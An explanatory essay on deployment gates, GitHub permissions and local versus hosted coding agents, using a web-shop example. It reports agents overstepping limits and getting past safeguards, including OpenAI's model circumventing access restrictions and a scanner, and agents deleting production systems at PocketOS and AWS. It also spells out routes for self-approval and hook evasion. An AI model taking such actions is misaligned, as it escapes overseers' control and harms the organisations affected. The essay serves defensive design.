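# Deployment gates and pull-based GitOps as limits on coding agents with repository write access

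## How code reaches production, and the claim to be tested

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes or pushes changes to a software repository. The repository is where a team stores its shared code and the history of changes to it. Production is the set of live systems that customers use. Most organisations move code from the repository to production through a pipeline of automated jobs that build, test and install the program.

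Many organisations now let agents write to their repositories but still want a person to decide what reaches production. They have several controls for this. A deployment gate is a check that must pass before a job can install anything. Organisations can also issue short-lived credentials only to approved jobs. In pull-based GitOps, software inside production fetches the approved version from a repository, so no outside job needs permission to push it in. For infrastructure, a team can compute a change in one step and apply it in another.

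All of these controls rely on a separation between accepting code and running it. Many pipelines lack that separation, and the easiest way to see why is to follow one change all the way through.

### One change, from commit to customer

Suppose a web shop's developers keep the application in one GitHub repository. The repository holds the source code, a workflow file that deploys the shop, and a directory of infrastructure files that describe its database, network and other cloud resources. Its main branch, the official version of the code, is protected. Three things exist outside the repository: a GitHub setting called the "production" environment; a role at the cloud provider, which is a set of permissions that a job can take on; and the cluster of machines that runs the shop. A developer asks an agent with write access to the repository to fix a bug that applies vouchers twice.

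The agent edits the code, commits the change and pushes it to its own branch. This requires write access but no one's approval. GitHub's Write role allows much more than proposing patches, which is the agent's usual job. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, an account with this role can approve and merge pull requests, create, edit and run workflows, and create or replace the secrets that workflows use. Only an administrator can change the branch protection rules or merge into a protected branch without the required approvals.

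Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its branch into main, which starts the first part of the pipeline. GitHub Actions is GitHub's pipeline service, and a "workflow" is its pipeline definition, a file in the repository that lists the events that start the pipeline and the jobs to run. Each job runs on a runner, which is either a fresh virtual machine from GitHub or a machine the organisation hosts. Here the job runs the shop's tests on the agent's version of the code, so the agent's code executes on the runner before any person has looked at it.

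What the code can do there depends largely on which secrets the job can read. A secret is a password or key stored at the level of an organisation, a repository or an environment. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if it explicitly includes it. This restriction is weaker when the contributor can edit the workflow.

The protected main branch is the first limit on an agent with write access. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes how an administrator can require a number of approving reviews, approval of the latest push by someone other than whoever pushed it, and passing status checks, which are the results that test jobs post. By default these rules don't apply to administrators, or to an agent working under an administrator's account, unless someone extends them to everybody. Anyone with write access, including the agent, can also set the result of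 a status check unless an administrator has named the one app whose result counts, so without that restriction a passing check is poor evidence that the tests passed.

Once the pull request satisfies the rules, merging it takes only write access, so an agent can do it without a person. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* describes a coding tool that fixes pull requests and merges them. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that changed both a program and the files that deploy it, and found that 43.1% to 56.2% were merged without human inspection. Those that people did review waited between about 16 and 50 hours, which gives a maintainer some reason to skip the review. Human developers' changes of the same kind showed no such split. Some of the uninspected merges may be repository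 owners accepting their own agents' work, a possibility the study considers, but a rule requiring a second person's review would have held those back too.

The merge counts as a push to main, and in the web shop that push starts the deployment workflow. One job builds a container image, a packaged copy of the program with everything it needs to run, and another deploys it. In GitHub's sample workflow file, one setting starts the job on every push to main, and another, "environment: production", links the job to the production environment. The environment's rules are in the platform's settings. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, if the environment has required reviewers, the job waits until one of them approves it, and only then can it read the environment's secrets. The shop's job then takes on the cloud role and deploys the new image to the cluster.

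If no required reviewers or other rules delay the job, merging the change deploys it. This is a common form of continuous deployment, which GitHub's *Continuous deployment* defines as the use of automation to publish and deploy updates, typically after an automatic build and test. Whoever approves the pull request is therefore also deciding what goes to production, whether or not they think of it that way.

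Release is the last step, and people often confuse it with deployment. Thoughtworks' *Decoupling deployment from release* (2015), an entry in the consultancy's regular survey of techniques, recommends using "deploy" for installing a change on a team's systems and "release" for exposing a feature to users. The voucher fix does both at once, since customers get the new calculation as soon as the cluster runs the new image. A redesigned checkout page might instead be in production for weeks before someone turns it on with a feature flag, a switch that the running program reads. Shore and Warden (2021), in *Feature Flags*, observe that for many teams deployment and release are the same, because whatever is in the deployed branch is live. If such a team also deploys on every merge, then merging, deploying and releasing are a single decision, and an agent that gets a change into main has also released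 it to customers.

### The pipeline as an amplifier

Even if an agent can only push text to a branch, the pipeline turns that text into actions by machines with far more authority. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls this privilege amplification. In its scenario, the agent runs in a sandbox, a confined container with few rights, but it can write scripts and start workflows that run elsewhere with production credentials, network access and permission to deploy. This requires no software flaw, because every component works as intended.

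Very little of this is specific to AI. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026), a catalogue of designs for continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment (CI/CD) pipelines, describes the same problem with human contributors. A pipeline has access to most of a system, and nearly everyone on the project uses it, including people who aren't authorized to access some of the things it can. The agent is another such contributor, but it also reads text from strangers and may act on it.

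Goel tested the idea on a small scale, with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In one of his four scenarios, pipeline scripts leaked secrets, and the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs. With a policy check in place, it never behaved unsafely and still finished its task every time. Ten runs of one model on a synthetic task show that this can happen but not how often, and Goel doesn't claim more. He also suggests that an agent could get around approval gates by chaining workflow triggers together. But on GitHub, a job that refers to a gated environment waits no matter how its workflow started, so being able to start workflows isn't enough. The amplification matters where jobs that no gate covers can reach powerful credentials.

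*GHAgentCI* (2026), a dataset of pipelines that call coding agents directly, provides partial evidence from 9,265 workflows of how tightly organisations restrict such jobs. Most of the workflows have the agent review code or sort incoming issues, and only 5.7% have it implement changes. Among those that an issue or a comment can start, 85% restrict who may trigger them, but only 19% explicitly declare the permissions of the job's token, the credential the job uses to act on the repository. The other 81% fall back on default permissions, which an administrator may have set to read-only, so they are not all dangerous. But a reader cannot tell from the workflow file alone what the agent's job is able to do.

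*From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority. Data-plane authority covers work inside a pipeline run, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority covers the pipeline's configuration, the deployment policies and the approval gates. None of the systems the paper examined gives an agent control-plane authority without human approval, but the evidence comes partly from vendors' documentation and concerns how the products behave by design, not what their permissions allow. GitHub's Write role includes editing workflows, so an agent given data-plane work routinely holds a permission that touches the control plane. The review on main and the settings around it limit how the agent can use that permission, and Barnes and colleagues agree that the safety of current systems comes from these external controls. They found no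 system with built-in guarantees about the agent itself.

### Three ways an agent can promote its own change

An agent might put its own change into production by mistake. For example, the developer who wanted the voucher fix might say "get this working", and the agent might find a failed deployment and run it again. In a milder case from Goel's test, the agent used a general command shell in four runs out of ten, although the task needed only file reading and writing. The @IT trade article *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* similarly attributes several real production losses to agents choosing what they judged best with the permissions they had.

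Alternatively, text that the agent read may have steered it. In this attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a bug report, a code comment or a web page, and the agent follows them as though its user had written them. Goel's agent followed planted instructions in nine runs out of ten. A content filter reduced that to five, a much poorer result than his other defences achieved. He attributes the filter's poor result to the difficulty of telling a planted instruction from legitimate material when both are part of the task.

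The remaining possibility is that an agent knowingly exceeds its instructions. Goel's threat model leaves this out because it assumes agents that are "benign but fallible". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes an incident that makes that assumption harder to rely on. OpenAI had told an internal model, built to work unattended for long periods, to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions call for a pull request on GitHub. The model followed those instead, spent an hour getting past the restrictions that blocked outside access, and opened a pull request on the public repository. Earlier models had hit the same restrictions and given up. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

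Nobody wrote the benchmark's instructions to mislead the model, and it faced both a contrary order and a barrier, so this was not clearly a case of steering, even though the model did what a text told it to do. A second case in OpenAI's account is better evidence of knowledge. After a scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions, the model wrote, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was working around the scanner. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring, and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. These are a company's own reports about limited internal use, and they don't give a rate of circumvention.

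An agent that makes mistakes will mostly take the ordinary path to production, so a gate on that path catches most of its errors. A steered agent takes whatever path an outsider picks, and a persistent agent may try many. Either could reach production by an obscure route that no sensible contributor would use, if the permissions leave it open.

### Seven premises

The claim is that an agent with write access cannot reach production by itself. "Reach production" must include any change to the live program, its configuration or the infrastructure it runs on. "By itself" means without approval from a person who could have refused. With these definitions, the claim depends on seven premises.

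1. The agent cannot act as the approver. GitHub's Write role includes the right to approve pull requests, so an agent with a second account, or with a colleague's credentials, could supply the approval that a rule asks for. Anthropic advises teams to make sure that code owners, the designated reviewers for parts of a repository, are people, and to keep those people's credentials away from agents.

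2. Deployment waits for someone other than the initiator, the identity that started it. If it doesn't wait, the merge is the deployment; if the initiator can approve, the wait is a formality.

3. The agent cannot change the gate by changing files. The workflow file sits in the repository where the agent writes, and so does the file that names the code owners. A gate defined only there is open to revision by the party it is meant to stop.

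4. Production credentials go only to the approved job. Any other job that holds them can deploy to the web shop's cluster without passing the gate.

5. What runs is what the approver approved. An approval attaches to a particular version, and it is worth nothing if a different image, or an altered dependency, arrives in the cluster under the same name.

6. No other route alters production. In the web shop the infrastructure files can replace a database, and a feature flag can wake code that has been lying dormant for a month. A perfect gate on the deployment workflow covers neither.

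7. The approver can tell a harmful change from a sound one. Otherwise the first six premises only guarantee that a person will see the change before it does its damage.

The claim fails if any one of the first six conditions fails. For example, if an old deployment key remains as a repository secret, an agent could use it to deploy without approval from the production environment's reviewers. These six conditions are mostly matters of configuration, and an administrator can check them.

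Taken literally, the claim doesn't depend on premise 7, because an agent whose bad change was approved by a careless reviewer did not reach production by itself. But organisations require a person's approval so that someone will catch bad changes. The web shop wants the reviewer to notice if the voucher fix also changes where the payment page sends card numbers, and no GitHub setting can ensure that the reviewer does.

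## Whose identity the agent acts under: hosted and local agents

Premise 1 is that the agent cannot act as the approver. GitHub cannot check this directly, because it can identify the account that sent an approval and that account's permissions, but cannot determine whether a person or a program was using the account. The premise therefore depends on which accounts the agent can use, and that depends mostly on where the agent runs. A hosted agent runs on a platform's machines under its own bot identity, while a local agent runs on a developer's machine with the developer's credentials.

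The same model can power a hosted agent and a local one. If the web shop's developer assigns the voucher bug to a hosted agent, the fix arrives under the agent's name. If the developer instead asks an assistant in their code editor, the fix arrives under the developer's name, and GitHub treats it like code the developer wrote.

### GitHub's Copilot cloud agent

Copilot cloud agent is GitHub's hosted agent. A developer assigns it an issue or mentions it in a comment, and it works in a temporary environment where it can edit code and run tests. Its access is much narrower than GitHub's Write role. According to GitHub's account of the agent's risks, it can push to only one branch. If someone mentions it on an existing pull request, it gets that pull request's branch; otherwise it gets a new branch with a name that begins with "copilot/". Its credential allows only simple pushes, and it can't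 run "git push" or other Git commands directly. It opens pull requests as drafts and can't mark them ready for review, approve them or merge them.

According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, each task also covers only one repository and produces one pull request, and a session lasts at most 59 minutes. An administrator can let the agent read other repositories, but the agent can't change them in the same run.

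GitHub also restricts the person who asked for the work. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the requester's approval doesn't count toward the required number, so someone else has to approve. Without this restriction, developers could get around the usual rule against approving their own pull requests by asking Copilot for a change and then approving it. The same restriction applies to automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event. GitHub attributes the work to whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve it.

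This rule has an effect only if the repository requires approvals. If it requires none, the requester can mark the draft ready and merge it alone. The agent still hasn't reached production by itself, because a person decided to merge, but that person also started the work.

### The "Approve and run workflows" click

In the web shop, the test job ran the agent's code before anyone had looked at it. With Copilot's default settings, that job would wait. GitHub (2025) introduced this restriction as a preview in April 2025. Now, when Copilot pushes to a pull request, none of the repository's workflows run until a user with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub treats Copilot like a stranger contributing to an open-source project because workflows may have access to tokens and secrets.

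Clicking to let the workflows run is a weaker check than a review. It requires only write access, and GitHub's documentation doesn't exclude the requester from doing it. The person clicking may just want to know whether the tests pass, and may plan to read the code afterwards. GitHub instead advises inspecting the changes, especially any to workflow files, before letting the workflows run.

Administrators can also let Copilot coding agent's Actions workflows run without a person's approval. GitHub announced this setting in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (March 2026), on the grounds that waiting for a person slows down the agent's work. GitHub warns that the setting may give unreviewed code written by Copilot write access to the repository or access to GitHub Actions secrets.

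This is the privilege amplification that Goel describes. A test script that Copilot wrote runs with the workflow's token and secrets, not with Copilot's narrow credential. Maintainers who want the faster feedback should first make the repository's workflow tokens read-only and move deployment secrets into the protected environment. They may not need the setting, since Copilot can already run many tests in its own environment without those secrets.

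### Other settings that weaken the separation

Copilot's defaults support premise 1 well, but an administrator can undo them in several other places without meaning to.

GitHub keeps GitHub Actions secrets out of the agent's sessions and provides a separate store for any secrets the agent needs. If the web shop puts a cloud key in that store so that Copilot can read error logs, Copilot can also do anything else the key allows. A key that can only read logs avoids this.

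Copilot is subject to the same rulesets as human developers, but some rules block it altogether, such as one that accepts commits only from named authors. GitHub suggests adding Copilot to the list of actors that may bypass the ruleset. Because this exempts Copilot from every rule in the ruleset, it is safer to put the incompatible rule in a separate ruleset and exempt Copilot only from that one. Rules requiring signed commits were a common reason for an exemption, but GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced in April that the agent can now comply with them.

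The newest of these settings concerns approvals by Copilot code review, a separate GitHub product that comments on pull requests. In late August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended the product's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. A few days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let the product's approvals count toward the required number. The option is in public preview and off by default.

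Neither announcement excludes the cloud agent's pull requests from these approvals. If nothing else excludes them, a developer working in a repository that requires one approval could ask Copilot for a change, let Copilot code review approve it, and merge it. No second person would be involved, even though GitHub discounts the requester's approval in order to bring one in. Strictly speaking, the cloud agent still wouldn't have approved its own work. Administrators can leave the option off or limit it to chosen file paths, such as documentation.

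### Hosted agents inside a pipeline

Anthropic's Claude Code can run on a developer's machine or unattended in a pipeline job. For pipeline jobs, Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment* recommends an arrangement close to Copilot's. In this arrangement, the agent acts under its own identity, so the logs separate its actions from those of the engineer who started it. It submits all its changes as pull requests and cannot push to main. It runs in a container with short-lived tokens and, by default, no production credentials.

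The main difference is that GitHub built Copilot's limits into the service, whereas someone at the web shop would have to build Claude Code's. If a hurried engineer gives the job a broad token, Claude Code gets the same broad access.

Anthropic's design also lets the agent deploy, through tools called "release", "status" and "rollback". The agent reaches them over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software, and each environment has its own server. The staging job holds only the staging token, so the production server rejects its requests. In production, a script blocks every release unless a release manager has approved a change ticket for that exact version.

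Rollback in production needs no new approval, because Anthropic treats it as a procedure that people approved in advance. By the definition used here, an agent that can roll back production can change production by itself. It can't choose the version, since the tool takes no input, but it could bring back a bug that customers had stopped seeing. That risk is probably acceptable for the sake of quick recovery from an outage, provided the organisation knows about it.

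GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents in GitHub's own pipelines, is stricter about write access. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the system compiles each workflow into a job with explicit permissions and outputs. The agent can use tools that read from GitHub. When it asks to open a pull request, a separate trusted component holds the request instead of carrying it out immediately. This lets the agent propose a change without holding a credential that would allow it to make the change itself.

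### What a local agent inherits

A local agent has no such identity of its own. It runs as a program under the developer's account on the machine, and it can generally use whatever the developer's other programs can use:

- Git keys. With the developer's SSH key, which proves the developer's identity to GitHub, the agent can push to every repository and branch that the developer can.
- Platform tokens. Developers often keep a GitHub token in a file or an environment variable. Depending on its permissions, it can open, approve and merge pull requests. If the developer is an administrator, some branch rules may not apply to it either.
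- Cloud sessions. The cloud provider's command-line tools store keys or temporary logins on disk, and these carry the developer's role at the provider.
- Cluster access. A developer who has inspected the web shop's cluster probably has a configuration file containing its address and a login.

Tools that restrict the agent don't necessarily keep it away from these files. According to Anthropic's guidance for regulated companies, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can by default read most of the machine, including the folder of SSH keys and the file of Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials. The guidance includes settings that block those reads and remove the GitHub token from the environment of sandboxed commands, but an organisation has to add them.

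GitHub describes Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, as asking for explicit permission before every action and working only in the current directory. The permission requests let the developer stop a bad command, but approving a command doesn't change whose identity it runs under.

### Why a stored credential can't give an independent approval

GitHub's restrictions on Copilot reserve approving, merging, and clicking the button that runs workflows for a person's account. A local agent that can use the developer's token may therefore be able to perform some of these acts, and GitHub will record them as the developer's.

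Suppose a colleague at the web shop asks Copilot to change the payment page. The colleague's approval won't count, so someone else, such as the developer, must approve the change. But if the developer's local agent can read a token with permission to approve pull requests, the agent can give that approval itself. It could do this without bad intentions, for example because someone told it to "clear the review queue".

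Giving the agent its own account, as is usually advised, can by itself make matters worse. While a local agent pushes under the developer's name, the developer is the author, and GitHub won't accept the author's approval. Pushing under a bot's name makes the developer an eligible reviewer. If the developer's token is still on the machine, the agent can then write the change as the bot and approve it as the developer. When someone requests a change from GitHub's own hosted agent, GitHub doesn't count that person's approval, but it has no comparable record of who directed an ordinary bot account.

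The agent therefore needs a separate place to run as well as a separate account, such as a container or virtual machine that holds the agent's credentials and none of the developer's. The agent's work then appears under its own name, and any approval under the developer's name comes from the developer.

Narrow token permissions limit what an agent can do with the credentials it can still reach. With a token that can push branches but has no permission over pull requests, the agent cannot approve a pull request, and the developer can open one by hand. Short lifetimes also help, though an agent can do as much with a temporary login as with a permanent one until it expires.

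Another approach is to make the approval depend on something that isn't stored on the machine. An approval system can require a fresh login confirmed by touching a hardware key, which an agent running commands can't do. The system has to require this login at the moment of approval. If the user logs in only once in the morning, the session stays on the machine all day and the agent may be able to use it.

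The developer's machine shouldn't hold standing production credentials, which work at any time without a request. Many organisations avoid them in their pipelines by issuing each job a temporary workload identity, but still leave an administrator's cloud key on a laptop for emergencies. It is better to grant emergency access for an hour after a second person agrees.

### Gates on the agent's own machine

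Many organisations also try to stop a local agent with checks inside its own software. A permission prompt pauses an action until the person at the keyboard agrees. A hook is a script that runs before an action and can allow it, block it or ask for confirmation. Anthropic describes a hook used as a release gate, which allows releases to the development environment, asks for confirmation before a release to staging, and blocks a production release without an approved ticket.

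Anthropic acknowledges that an engineer can get around the hook. If it is in the project's settings, the engineer can switch it off with one line in their local settings. An administrator can instead install it through managed settings, which the engineer's settings can't override, and keep the script in a folder that only administrators can write to. Even then, the script runs in the environment of the engineer's session, and an engineer who alters that environment can make it allow a production release. The script also tells staging from production by the server's name, which is chosen by whoever adds the server.

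These descriptions cover what an engineer could do, but an agent that runs commands under the engineer's account and edits files in their home directory could do some of it too, unless the sandbox prevents it.

A hook also covers only the actions it recognises. Anthropic's example checks calls to a tool named "release", so it doesn't catch a shell command that sends the same request straight to the deployment server. Anthropic notes that blocking the agent's web tool likewise doesn't stop a shell command from reaching the network, and it offers a sandbox that allows connections only to approved addresses. The sandbox covers only the shell commands that the agent runs, and local MCP servers run outside it.

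How well the settings limit the agent also depends on how the company delivers them. Settings sent from Anthropic's administration console don't apply when Claude Code uses a third-party provider such as Amazon Bedrock, and an engineer can get around them on a device the company doesn't manage. Device-management software enforces the settings more strongly, but by default, if the console sets even one policy, Claude Code ignores most of the device-managed settings without warning.

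Anthropic's advice for the server-name problem is to have the production deployment server check the ticket too, which would also deal with most of the other weaknesses. This moves the gate from the client, the machine where the agent runs, to the platform. GitHub's branch protection already works this way. GitHub's servers refuse a forbidden push whether it comes from Claude Code, a script or a person. Once the server checks the ticket, production no longer depends on the hook, but the hook is still useful because it stops honest mistakes early and gives the agent instructions for getting approval.

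A check can appear on a platform's website without being a platform gate. GitHub, for example, lets agents suggest changes to issues for a person to approve. GitHub (2026) calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can skip the suggestion and make the change. A gate is on the client if the agent could get past it by sending the same request with a different program.

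### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, AWS had an outage in Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had caused it. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, an article in The Decoder, relays the report. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption that began after engineers let Kiro make certain changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the report, AWS treated such tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions, and the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that was normally required.

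Amazon rejected this account the next day. It attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". Its statement doesn't address whether Kiro deleted anything, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

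The argument about blame has continued over later outages. Fortune (2026) reported in March that an internal Amazon document prepared for a meeting had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI wasn't the cause.

On premise 1, both sides agree that someone's role reached production without a second person's review. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon is right that any tool could have done the same with that role. But because Kiro inherited the engineer's identity, it had no separate role that AWS's access controls could have restricted. Amazon also cites Kiro's default of asking before it acts, but that prompt goes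 to the same engineer who started the work.

### The PocketOS deletion

The other incident has first-hand accounts from both companies involved. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses and kept its database with a hosting company called Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups that PocketOS relied on.

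Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he had no idea that it could delete anything. When critics suggested that he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. Most local agents generally get their credentials in much the same way.

Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main events. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, and Railway honoured the request as it would have honoured one from a pipeline. Railway later recovered the data, which Crane didn't yet know when he wrote his post. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion took effect at once because it came through the API. Users who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but API deletions had no such delay. Railway has since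 added one.

Crane says every Railway token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or even a single environment, but concedes that the company didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be right. A token restricted to staging couldn't have deleted the production volume. But if the domains belonged to production services, PocketOS would have needed a production token, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention one that could only manage domains. The 48-hour delay would have helped whether the token was limited or not.

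Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession", written after Crane asked why it had acted. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it did something. The rule it quoted is more informative, because it forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the database through a request to a hosting company, which that rule didn't cover. Crane concludes that such instructions are advisory and that enforcement has to happen in the token system and the API. He also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one by text message.

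The agent at PocketOS deleted the database without changing code, opening a pull request or trying to deploy, so a deployment gate would not have stopped it, even one that required three reviewers for every deployment. Removing the token from the machine would have prevented the deletion.

### Which identity each control receives

The table applies to Copilot with its default settings, a pipeline set up as Anthropic recommends, and a local agent on a machine that still has the developer's credentials.

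| Control | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code in a pipeline | Local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing code | Its own identity, for one branch | Its own identity, with no push to main | The developer's, for every branch the developer can push to |
| Required approvals | None: it can't approve, and the requester's approval doesn't count | Its own; its token decides whether it can approve | The developer's, on other people's and bots' pull requests |
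| Starting workflows | Its own, and they wait for a person's click | Its own; the kind of token decides whether they start | The developer's, with no click |
| Merging | None: it can't merge | Its own, subject to branch protection | The developer's, with any administrator's exemption |
| Deployment gate | None: whoever merges starts the deployment | Its own, and the release manager approves | The developer's, including as reviewer if the developer is one |
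| Cloud provider and cluster | None, unless someone adds a secret for it | Its own short-lived tokens, with none for production by default | The developer's stored keys and logins |

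## Protected environments, required reviewers and the ban on self-review

Premise 2 is that deployment waits for approval from someone other than the initiator. GitHub's control for this is the protected environment, a named deployment target whose rules and secrets the platform holds. Once an administrator has set one up, jobs that refer to it wait for approval. A separate setting, off by default, stops the initiator from giving that approval, and its effect depends on which account GitHub treats as the initiator.

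### How a job waits for approval

Suppose the developer has just merged the voucher fix, and the web shop's production environment has required reviewers. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* and its companion pages describe what happens next:

1. The merge starts the workflow. The job that builds the container image runs at once, because it doesn't refer to an environment.
2. The deployment job refers to production, so GitHub holds it before any of its commands run.
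3. GitHub evaluates the environment's rules, all of which have to pass.
4. A reviewer sees a notification, opens the run, selects the environment and clicks either "Approve and deploy" or "Reject". Rejecting the job makes the workflow fail.
5. After the approval, and once any other rules have passed, the job starts and can read the environment's secrets.

If nobody responds within 30 days, the job fails, according to an older edition of GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*.

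The gate works because a job can't read the environment's secrets until a reviewer approves it. If the web shop keeps its deployment key only in the production environment, a job that leaves out the line "environment: production" runs without waiting but never gets the key. A job that names the wrong environment doesn't get the key either. According to GitHub's *Managing environments for deployment*, when a workflow refers to an environment that doesn't exist, GitHub creates it with no rules and no secrets. So if an agent invents an environment called "production-hotfix", its job starts immediately but can't deploy unless it finds a credential somewhere else.

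A job that sets "deployment: false" can use an environment's secrets without appearing in that environment's deployment history. GitHub (2026) added the setting in March for teams that use environments mainly to organise their secrets. Required reviewers and wait timers still apply, but an administrator can't tell from the deployment history alone which jobs have received production secrets.

### The rules and their limits

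An administrator can list up to six people or teams as required reviewers, and only one of them has to approve a job. Adding reviewers makes the gate easier to pass. If the web shop lists its whole engineering team of 40, any of those 40 accounts can approve a job. One of them may be the agent's, since organisations often grant write access by adding an account to a team. An administrator can't use GitHub's required-reviewer rule to require two approvals, or one from each of two teams.

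Reviewers need only read access to the repository, so a release manager can approve deployments without being able to push or merge code. If an agent obtained the release manager's login, it couldn't use that login to write the change it was approving.

A wait timer delays a job by 1 to 43,200 minutes (30 days). This gives people time to object, but the job goes ahead if nobody does, so a timer alone doesn't satisfy premise 2.

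Administrators can also restrict which branches and tags may deploy. The "Protected branches only" option lets every branch deploy if no branch in the repository has a protection rule. "Selected branches and tags" is more predictable because it matches them by name. When a pull request starts a run, the name isn't simply the branch name, which matters if the change alters the pipeline itself. Accepting deployments only from main is a weak restriction if anyone can push to main, so the web shop needs protection on that branch as well.

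Custom rules let an outside service decide whether a deployment can proceed. The service connects through a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity on the platform. GitHub's examples are Datadog and Honeycomb, which monitor running systems, and ServiceNow, which manages change requests. The feature is still in public preview, and an environment can have at most six rules enabled at once. An app that waits for someone to approve a change ticket can add a person's judgement, provided the agent can't approve the ticket, but an app that approves a deployment because error rates look normal does not.

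By default, administrators can bypass all of these rules and force a waiting job to start. GitHub (2023) introduced this as a way to "break glass" in an emergency. The administrator clicks "Start all waiting jobs", enters a comment and confirms. While this exception is on, an administrator, or an agent using an administrator's account, can start a deployment and bypass these rules without anyone else's approval.

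Administrators can switch the exception off for an environment. They can still edit the environment's rules by changing its settings, and an agent with an administrator's token may be able to do the same. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deployment environments*, a "fine-grained" token needs write permission for repository administration to make this change. An older "classic" token needs only the "repo" scope, which people routinely grant for everyday work on private code. An administrator who keeps a classic token on a laptop with a local agent has probably given that agent the means to remove the reviewers. A fine-grained token without the administration permission avoids this.

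The price of the gate may matter more to a small company than any of these details. Public repositories get all the rules on every current GitHub plan. Private repositories get environments, their secrets and branch restrictions on the Pro and Team plans, but required reviewers, wait timers and custom rules only on Enterprise. If the web shop has a private repository on the Team plan, it can restrict deployments to the main branch but can't require a person to approve them. Premise 2 then fails however the administrator configures GitHub, and the review before merging is the only human check left.

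### What counts as one's own deployment

Until October 2023, a required reviewer could start a deployment and then approve it. That month, GitHub announced an option to make a different reviewer sign off, "rather than the same user who triggered the run" (*Actions*). An administrator has to tick a box to turn it on for each environment.

GitHub variously describes the person barred from approving a deployment as the user who initiated the deployment, triggered the run or created the job. None of these descriptions refers to the code's author. When a merge starts the deployment, the initiator is the account that merged. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* likewise notes that the "pushed by" label on a run shows the pusher, not the author.

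GitHub claims that the option to prevent self-review ensures deployments are "always reviewed by more than one person". This is roughly right when people write and merge their own changes, since the person who starts the deployment has at least seen the code, but it is wrong when a bot starts the deployment.

The table shows what happens to the voucher fix when the option is on, main requires no review, administrator bypass is off, and the developer who asked for the fix is one of several required reviewers. An independent person is someone who neither wrote nor asked for the change and who made a decision that could have stopped it.

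| What happens | Initiator | Can the developer approve? | Independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the fix and the developer merges it | The developer | No | One, the reviewer |
| The agent writes the fix and merges it under its own account | The agent's account | Yes | None, if the developer approves |
| The agent writes the fix and a colleague merges it | The colleague | Yes | One, the colleague |
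| The agent merges the fix and a nightly schedule deploys it | The account GitHub associates with the schedule; GitHub doesn't specify whether the ban applies to it | Yes, unless that account is the developer's and the ban applies | None, if the developer approves |
| The agent writes and merges the fix through the developer's account | The developer | No | One, the reviewer |
| The agent merges under its own account and approves through the developer's | The agent's account | Yes, so the agent can too | None, and no person has judged the change at all |
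| The developer starts the deployment and the agent re-runs it under its own account | Not specified: the developer or the agent's account | Only if the re-run counts as the agent's | One or none |
| The agent pushes the fix to main with a deploy key | Not specified; the run's label shows the administrator who verified the key | Probably, unless the developer is that administrator | None, if the developer approves |

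The second row is likely to be the most common, because it needs only a bot account that can merge. A person still has to approve the deployment, so the agent hasn't reached production by itself. But the organisation thinks its rules require two people to review every deployment, when the only reviewer here is the person who wanted the change.

Requiring a review on main may not help, because the developer could approve an ordinary bot's pull request, let the bot merge it, and then approve the deployment. Both controls would pass without anyone else seeing the voucher fix. The limits on Copilot cloud agent prevent this.

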